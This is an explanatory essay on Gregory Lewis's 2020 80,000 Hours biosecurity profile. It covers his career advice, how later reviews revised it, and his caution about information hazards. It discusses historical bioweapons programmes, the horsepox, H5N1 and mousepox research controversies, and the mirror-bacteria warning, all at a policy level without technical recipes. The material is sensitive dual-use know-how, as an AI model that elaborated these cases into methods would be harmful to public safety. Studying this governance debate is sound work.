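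Lewis preferred steering existing biosecurity work toward GCBRs, followed by separate GCBR projects, and ranked untargeted work last. Conventional biosecurity already does much of what a longtermist would want. For example, disease surveillance can detect large outbreaks as well as small ones. Shifting even 1% of a $3 billion budget would move $30 million a year, comparable to the world's spending on AI safety at the time. Lewis also thought that reducing GCBRs required less basic conceptual work than reducing AI risk.

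Lewis quotes Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in support. Inglesby argues that people who study extreme events need the knowledge of those who handle ordinary epidemics, and would lose credibility with scientists if they formed a separate field. This is a good argument for joining existing institutions, but newcomers can redirect money only once they have some say over it, so Lewis's preference leads to slow careers in large organisations.

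In the interview, Lewis placed biology above nuclear weapons but a little below AI. He thought the gap with AI was small partly because biosecurity had more projects ready to start and very few people whose main concern was GCBRs. But he advised against choosing biology to hedge between causes, because someone who mainly cares about AI governance will probably do more good by working on it directly.

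80,000 Hours still ranks AI above biosecurity, because it thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and is more neglected. It also argues that the danger from biology is less speculative and that experts agree more about what to do about it. It is now more open to hedging between the two, and suggests that one policy career could reduce both risks. This makes more sense than it did in 2020, because biosecurity now includes limiting what AI models can do in biology.

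### The career advice of 2020

Lewis thought effective altruists' main contribution to biosecurity would be their concern for the long-term future, so he steered them towards jobs where they could set priorities. If an effective altruist doesn't become a vaccine researcher, another competent scientist can do the job about as well. An effective altruist who decides how to divide a science budget is harder to replace, because another person in that post might give the worst disasters much less weight.

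He distinguished explicit work, which targets GCBRs directly, from implicit work, in which people build a career in a nearby field and use their influence later. Few jobs of the explicit kind existed. He hoped the field would grow to absorb "dozens of suitable people", but until then he recommended the implicit approach to most newcomers as a "holding pattern". He listed the main employers in rough order of importance:

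1. the US government, including the defence, state and health departments and the intelligence agencies
2. the scientific community, especially synthetic biology, which designs and engineers living things
3. international organisations, such as the World Health Organization
4. academia and civil society
5. other national governments
6. public health and medicine

Lewis, a doctor, put medicine last because training takes so long and medical seniority may be worth less than experience elsewhere. He listed grant-making, operations, public advocacy, engineering and entrepreneurship under "speculative possibilities".

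Lewis advised students who could do either to learn a technical subject before policy, because science is harder to pick up later and people move from science to policy much more often than the other way. He valued doctorates and other advanced qualifications highly. He told Lempel and colleagues that in the academic groups he knew, directors had doctorates, staff had master's degrees and interns had bachelor's degrees. But he advised people whose talents lay in the humanities against forcing themselves through a science degree. The best contributors he saw had a "home discipline" that they knew well and then applied to GCBRs.

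US citizenship was the least flexible of Lewis's criteria. He considered it a practical requirement for serious work with parts of the American biodefence community and an advantage almost everywhere else. This follows from his ranking the US government first, but it makes his top recommendation unavailable to most of the world's readers. He called all his career advice very uncertain and told readers to do their own research before any big decision.

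### How 80,000 Hours changed the advice

80,000 Hours published a separate career review, *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, on 19 October 2021. A bibliography entry lists Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, as its only author (Todd, 2021). A podcast listing for the 11 April 2023 version credits both Todd and Lewis (2023), so Lewis probably joined as an author for that update.

The 2023 version keeps Lewis's emphasis on government, particularly in the United States, but treats policy and technical careers more evenly. It recommends "T-shaped" expertise, meaning deep knowledge of one area and working familiarity with many others. It also advises against agonising over which branch of biosecurity matters most, because individual jobs within a branch probably differ more than the branches do. It suggests that young people try low-commitment tests such as internships, and that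 experienced people look for ways to use the skills they have.

The May 2026 rewrite, *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, made a bigger change. The podcast listing credits Gertler and Lewis, but much of the 2023 text survives, so it is unclear from the credit who wrote the new advice. The review's list of suitable people now starts with "practical builders": founders, engineers, salespeople, manufacturers and operations managers. In 2020, Lewis had listed most of these as speculative options. 80,000 Hours argues that biosecurity lacks such people more than AI safety does, because many of the best biosecurity ideas are ready to scale up, which requires factories, contracts and delivery to many places. Health care is also slow and heavily regulated, so someone who can shorten a six-month wait is especially useful.

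This partly departs from Lewis's argument about who is easy to replace. A founder who chooses which product to build is setting priorities, as Lewis wanted, but an operations manager usually isn't. The case for becoming an operations manager depends on a shortage of good candidates, and 80,000 Hours gives plausible reasons to expect one but no figures on vacancies or applicants.

The companion profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, shows what the builders would build. 80,000 Hours highlights three kinds of work:

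- **Detection.** Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater, instead of testing for known diseases. This could reveal an infection that spreads for years before it causes symptoms. The 2026 US budget includes money for a national detection system.
- **Protective equipment.** Reusable respirators with a flexible seal filter out about 99% of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that stockpiles for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years.
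- **Access controls.** Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer, and developers can restrict the most capable biological AI models and the most sensitive data.

Lewis had already praised surveillance by sequencing in 2020, but the emphasis on equipment is new. It reflects an argument that 80,000 Hours attributes to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Someone could in theory design a pathogen to evade vaccines and drugs, but a physical barrier should still keep it out of the body. The respirator plan costs a fifth as much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's hypothetical programme. It would therefore be as cost-effective if it cut extinction risk by 0.2% of its current level, though no one has shown that it would.

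After Lewis wrote the profile, COVID-19 exposed shortages of protective equipment, and engineers gained more developed proposals to work on. The field's focus also shifted with changes in funding. In a series of anonymous interviews for 80,000 Hours, one expert told Franz and Alexanian that effective altruists' biosecurity work was "all policy" in 2018 and that technical projects drew much more attention from 2020 to 2022. Attention then returned to policy, partly because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded effective altruist causes. The same expert called protective equipment "absurdly neglected" and thought that even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late in the worst cases.

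Other interviewees disagreed about priorities. One wanted more people in intelligence and law enforcement, which is close to Lewis's original advice. Another thought screening DNA orders was the best way to stop malicious actors, while the expert who favoured protective equipment believed screening already had plenty of attention. 80,000 Hours' three favourites are therefore defensible, but its interviews do not show a consensus behind them.

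Lewis's first-choice employer has also become less dependable. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, reported that federal biodefence bodies employed tens of thousands of people and had over $20 billion in 2024, before the second Trump administration began to cut or close many of their programmes. ASPR, which was on Lewis's list of employers, asks for $3.3 billion in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, $355 million less than in 2026. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) calls for "reversing the decline of the biodefense enterprise". Total spending can still rise while particular agencies shrink, and 80,000 Hours still thinks the United States probably offers the best opportunities. But newcomers now have more reason to check whether a programme is likely to last before planning a career around it.

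### Did the profile change anyone's career?

The clearest evidence of influence is in 80,000 Hours' later pages. The companion profile repeats, often almost word for word, Lewis's account of four historical plagues, including the death tolls and caveats, and his comparison of accidents with deliberate attacks. Both versions of the career review recommend his reading list. His work clearly shaped how 80,000 Hours explains the problem, though some of the continuity comes from Lewis himself, who is a named contributor.

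Evidence of the profile's effect on readers is much weaker. At the end of the profile, 80,000 Hours says that its advising service has "helped dozens of people formulate their plans" and introduced them to academic mentors. It does not say how many of those people had read the profile, how many went on to work in biosecurity, or how many would have done so anyway.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman gives a more specific account in *Jeff Kaufman*, on effective altruism's main website. He had spent years earning money to give away, and he and his wife Julia had donated $2 million. In 2022 someone from 80,000 Hours told him that biosecurity had changed and now had projects where someone with his background could contribute a lot. He realised that the work was close to what he already did, handling very large amounts of data efficiently. Kaufman credits that conversation, not Lewis's profile, for his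 move to biosecurity. He moved because suitable projects had appeared, which Lewis could not have reported in 2020.

The profile's effect is hard to isolate because it came out just as COVID-19 gave millions of people a reason to think about biosecurity. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was also paying for much of the work that newcomers might join, and FTX money became available and then disappeared soon afterwards. The pandemic or either source of funding could explain any rise in biosecurity careers after March 2020. Advising records or surveys would be stronger evidence if people named the profile as a reason for changing their plans and, ideally, said what they would otherwise have done. The number who did so might be small even if the profile succeeded, since Lewis expected explicit GCBR work to need only dozens of people.

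## Why did the profile warn newcomers off independent research, and was it right?

Lewis wanted more people to work on GCBRs, but he did not want them to begin by investigating the dangers on their own. In the 80,000 Hours profile, he put discretion first among the traits he looked for, ahead of focus, knowledge of a relevant field and US citizenship. He wrote that the ideal was basically the opposite of "move fast and break things", because mistakes in biosecurity are easy to make and hard to fix. He had good reason to discourage amateurs from looking for new ways to cause harm, but his advice to leave the difficult decisions to a small community is harder to defend.

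### What Lewis asked newcomers not to do

Lewis's main concern was information hazards, the risks of spreading true information that someone could use to cause harm. He included not only recipes for pathogens but also "general heuristics or principles" that could make an attacker more effective, so in his view someone could add to the danger without publishing any technical details. People who have tried to use disease as a weapon have mostly been surprisingly incompetent, and he was eager for that to continue.

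Lewis also had political reasons for discretion. Biosecurity overlaps with diplomacy, security policy and the regulation of science, where an outsider can blunder into old conflicts. Effective altruists were newcomers among established experts, and he feared that a few careless words could lose the goodwill they had earned.

He encouraged people to read about the subject but advised care with original research. He thought the best protection was sometimes to avoid a line of research likely to uncover hazards. His two examples were "red teaming", in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses, and working out which genetic changes would make a given pathogen most dangerous. He called both "plausibly better not done at all, and certainly better not done publicly". He thought topics that favour defenders were safer, such as tracing a pathogen to its source, developing countermeasures faster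 and improving disease surveillance.

Lewis wanted hard cases settled by the consensus of people working on GCBRs, rather than by "amateurs working outside of it". He promised a list of self-contained projects for outsiders, which the online text still describes as "in development". He also followed his own advice by having several people repeatedly review the profile for information hazards. That was prudent, but readers cannot tell what the reviewers took out, or whether the published argument for worrying is complete.

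### When a warning gives attackers ideas

Lewis supports his concern about general ideas with two historical cases. Between the world wars, Western governments expressed alarm about biological weapons as they negotiated the Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. This alarm caught the attention of Shiro Ishii, who later built Japan's biological warfare programme. Lewis thinks it arguably prompted the programme, whose attacks he says killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who directed al-Qaeda's failed attempt to develop a biological weapon, wrote of such weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them".

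Lewis does not claim that either warning was a mistake, and he notes that the Geneva Protocol may have reduced the use of chemical and biological weapons in the Second World War. But the cases show that a sensible warning can backfire when the threat is an intelligent enemy.

Both cases are weaker evidence that newcomers should stay silent, because the warnings came from powerful governments, which have a much larger audience than a student's blog. Al-Zawahiri also wrote that his enemies had repeatedly said these weapons were simple to produce. So part of what attracted him was an exaggeration, and a more accurate account of the difficulties might have put him off.

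### One optimist is enough

Even if everyone means well, independent decisions can produce bad results. Suppose that 100 scientists could each carry out an experiment that would do more harm than good, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

This is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, the person who most overrates the benefits tends to decide for everyone. If each scientist first had to convince one colleague, who also had a 1% chance of error, the figure would fall to about 1%. That assumes their errors are independent. Colleagues who share training, a funder or an outlook will often make the same mistake, so consulting them helps much less.

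A strict rule of consensus creates the opposite problem, because the most cautious person decides for everyone. If any one of 100 reviewers could block a useful paper, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 63% of the time. The curse is a good reason to consult others before acting, but not to give each of them a veto.

Lewis's main illustration is a Canadian team's rebuilding of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. He had already asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether the project was a case of the curse. The team told regulators beforehand, but later reported that the regulators "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the work. Horsepox was not on the US list of controlled agents, and building a virus from scratch was not one of the seven types of experiment officially listed as needing special scrutiny. The journal *Science* declined the paper,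 partly because reviewing its possible misuse would be a burden, and another journal published it.

The avian influenza controversy began in 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. He joked that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". The work had passed institutional checks, and the US National Institutes of Health had funded it. Concern arose only after the results became known. A US advisory board then recommended against publishing them, but later revised its position. The next year, *Time* magazine named Fouchier one of the world's 100 most influential people, which supports Lewis's point that scientists have incentives other than the public good.

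Both cases are good evidence that oversight failed, but it is less clear what harm resulted. Defenders of the influenza research argued that it told health agencies which mutations to watch for in a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such synthesis would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. But the controversy did not create a lasting norm. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, reported that the company behind the horsepox project had since synthesised a second relative of smallpox, and that almost nobody had reacted.

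All these scientists were professionals with laboratories and funding. Their cases show that research needs better governance, but they give little reason for or against a newcomer writing an essay on biological risk.

### Weighing openness against secrecy

Before writing the profile, Lewis had set out a more detailed position with Millett and colleagues in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). The paper rejects a simple choice between openness and secrecy because either can backfire. It recommends that researchers look for hazards before starting a project and consider how much the results would help people with good and bad intentions. Researchers who disclose a hazard should do so in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors, for example by checking who has access or by publishing a finding without drawing attention to how someone could misuse it.

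In one of their cases, caution went wrong. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

Lewis and colleagues are more wary of a 2001 study in which Australian researchers, who were trying to control mice, made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. The study raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Some experts thought publication had helped, because it prompted work on drugs that would not depend on the vaccine. But a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, whereas the toxin was at worst a weapon of terror, so publishing the mousepox result needed a stronger justification.

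The right amount of secrecy also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easy idea themselves, so sharing it adds little risk and may help defenders. Secrecy is more useful against many unskilled attackers, who might never think of the idea. If Lewis is right that the danger will spread from states to less capable groups and individuals, secrecy should become more valuable over time. AI chatbots could undo this by giving unskilled attackers the ideas that researchers withhold.

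### The costs of secrecy

The most direct challenge to this caution came shortly before the profile. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish accepted that some information is dangerous, but complained that effective altruists used the phrase "info hazard" to end conversations, even about information that was already public. Their post lists several ways in which secrecy can do harm:

- Defenders cannot prepare for a threat that nobody will describe to them.
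- Dangerous projects continue because outsiders never hear about them. In the early 1970s, a graduate student mentioned a planned experiment with a tumour virus to people outside her laboratory, and their objections raised dangers that her group had not thought through.
- Talented people see little discussion of the worst risks and choose another field.
- Attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. More people probably know that the smallpox genome is online because of the efforts to restrict it.

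Lewis replied in the comments that he agreed with most of their advice about which topics were risky. He disagreed that effective altruists were missing much valuable discussion, and said that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. He described biosecurity as a mature field with powerful interests. He had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, which gave him roughly average credentials and below-average experience at most of the expert meetings he attended. In his view, good ideas usually failed because nobody had built enough support among governments, scientists and industry, and seldom because nobody had thought of them.

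This explains well why amateurs rarely achieve much, but it weakens the case for treating their silence as a safety measure. If the worry is that a clumsy post will embarrass effective altruists or annoy officials, people should say so. Caution that protects a movement's influence deserves less deference than caution that might prevent a plague. One of the post's authors replied that many people in these circles seemed to understand the idea of an information hazard better than biosecurity.

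Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. Critics within effective altruism argued in 2023 that junior researchers were adopting their seniors' priorities without learning the reasons for them, and that people advising governments could not fully explain their proposals. Thorstad wrote that senior effective altruists would not tell him exactly what the danger was. They also rejected his suggestion to have a government health agency or the CIA evaluate their concerns independently.

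One answer is that most policies do not depend on secret scenarios. COVID-19 is reason enough to stockpile ordinary masks, and past laboratory accidents are reason enough to improve safety. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) say they have been able to set their own priorities mostly from past weapons programmes and published research. Such evidence works well for measures that help in many kinds of outbreak, but it cannot settle whether a pandemic could cause extinction, because no historical case comes close. The claim that one could matters a great deal to longtermists, and it is the one outsiders are least able to examine. Independent reviewers with access to the sensitive material could check it without publishing anything, so Thorstad's suggestion was reasonable.

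The 2022 forecasting tournament had a similar problem. Williams explains that the organisers did not ask for written reasons for forecasts of catastrophe or extinction from pathogens, because the discussion might have generated information hazards. This is partly why the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters is so hard to explain. Participants did explain their forecasts about laboratory escapes and biological weapons, and the published reasons were general, such as how often attacks had happened before and whether states would find such weapons useful. The organisers could probably have asked for equally general reasons about extinction and reviewed them privately before publishing any.

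### Where the experts disagree

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, eleven established experts described how they handle information hazards. None proposed publishing instructions for a weapon, but they disagreed about almost every less extreme kind of disclosure.

Four experts wanted more openness. One said that when they entered the field, they struggled even to find out what problem they were supposed to solve. Another thought excessive care was currently a bigger problem than carelessness, and that a few people had used information hazards to gain "a great deal of power and influence". This expert said that those people's reasoning on other subjects, where it could be checked, contained too many mistakes to justify such trust. A third argued that exciting stories about plagues built in garages inspire attackers more than the truth, which is that such a project would be slow, expensive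 and likely to fail. The same expert complained that the US government withholds some dangerous sequences from the companies that screen DNA orders, so the companies don't know everything they should look for.

Two others leaned towards caution. One worried that even admitting a kind of harm is possible could be dangerous, and compared this with the early 1940s, when the possibility of an atomic bomb was secret. The other was irritated by colleagues who find an alarming paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, but also thought the field stayed quiet more out of diplomacy than out of concern about dangerous information. That supports Lewis's reply to Crawford and colleagues. Several of the rest said that how much to disclose depends on the audience, since a security official may need details that the public does not.

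Newcomers had no consensus to defer to, except on the most dangerous details. Lewis's advice to consult experienced people still makes sense, but the answer newcomers get will depend heavily on whom they ask.

They also disagreed about how long secrecy can last. One expert said people independently rediscover ideas all the time. Bakerlee and Alexanian respond that even a delay is valuable, and point out that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over 30 years and would become widely known after 10. Revealing it today would lengthen the period of danger from 20 years to 30, which they say could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

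That figure is far too high, because half of 5% is 2.5% of the existing risk, not 2.5 percentage points. At Lewis's estimate of 1% a century, the risk over 30 years is about 0.3%, and the disclosure would add 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 13,000. But a catastrophe on Lewis's scale would kill some 800 million people, so even this increase would mean about 60,000 deaths on average. The argument for delay still holds, as long as the design is real and early disclosure would not help anyone defend against it.

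### Mirror life

Mirror life is the strongest recent argument for looking for new dangers. The molecules in living things have a handedness, and scientists could in theory build bacteria from their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Nobody can make them yet, but 80,000 Hours thinks it might become possible in less than a decade. It calls the discovery of the danger "one of the biggest biosecurity wins in recent years", and adds that such searches can uncover information hazards and need careful handling.

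The work on mirror bacteria seems at first to contradict Lewis. The scientists explored a possible catastrophe and published a detailed technical report about it, which is close to the work he thought might be better not done at all. If everyone had strictly followed his advice, researchers might have kept working towards creating mirror bacteria without understanding the risk.

But the scientists did follow his advice about who should decide. They were a large group of specialists, many of whom had been working towards mirror bacteria. The warning also does well on the test that Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2018. The people most likely to create the danger soon were well-meaning scientists, who could change course once they knew about it, while an attacker could not yet use the information. Publishing a quick way to make an existing virus deadlier would fail the same test, because attackers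 could use the method before anyone had built a defence.

Mirror life is therefore evidence against a general rule that people should not search for new threats, but not against Lewis's warning to amateurs. It is also too early to be sure that the disclosure succeeded. A government weapons programme could have read the report, and al-Zawahiri's interest came to light only years after the warnings that prompted it.

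### What later guidance kept

80,000 Hours has become less consistent about the warning. In its earlier career review, it asked readers, "Are you able to be discreet about sensitive information concerning biorisks?" It dropped the question from the May 2026 rewrite, which does not mention information hazards, even in the notes. 80,000 Hours now tells early-career researchers that they can make vital contributions, citing two people who influenced US biodefence proposals before either had a doctorate. It also invites people to write op-eds and make videos and podcasts. But in the current problem profile, it still warns that the field involves information hazards and requires good judgement.

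Leaving out the warning makes sense for the engineers and managers 80,000 Hours now wants most, since someone who manufactures respirators has little need for dangerous information, but less sense for the scientists and communicators the same page recruits. 80,000 Hours could restore the warning with one sentence and a link.

Newcomers can find more practical help in Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance, which Will Saunter adapted for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Lewis gave feedback on it. They advise people not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, to use well-known historical examples and to consult others before publishing. They also list topics that seem safe to discuss, including the horsepox and mousepox papers, and suggest polite ways to change the subject. They make an exception for much of the work that tests whether AI models could help attackers, because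 it examines known dangers and can lead directly to better safeguards. They agree with the objection that such norms are awful for open reasoning.

This guidance improves on Lewis's advice because newcomers can apply most of it without knowing anyone in the field. It still relies on senior people for difficult cases. Bakerlee has worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, so some newcomers may hesitate to ask him questions that could make them look careless, although the guidance lets them contact him anonymously.

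Institutions have also begun to adopt what Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for a research centre at RAND, an American policy institute. Researchers assess a project before, during and after it is carried out, and score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. These scores place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk, and an independent body checks the judgement. Most projects could go ahead, some would have to leave out sensitive methods or data, and a few would stop. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fail.

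Funders and governments are moving in the same direction. NTI (2026), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, advises funders to consider information hazards when reviewing proposals. Canada issued a guideline on dual-use research on 31 March 2026 (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Publication of the Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research*, 2026). The United States had new guidance on high-risk research by September, according to the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (*Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education*, 2026).

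These procedures mostly reach people who have an employer, a grant or a laboratory. Lewis was most worried about people who work alone without funding, and they may never encounter the procedures.
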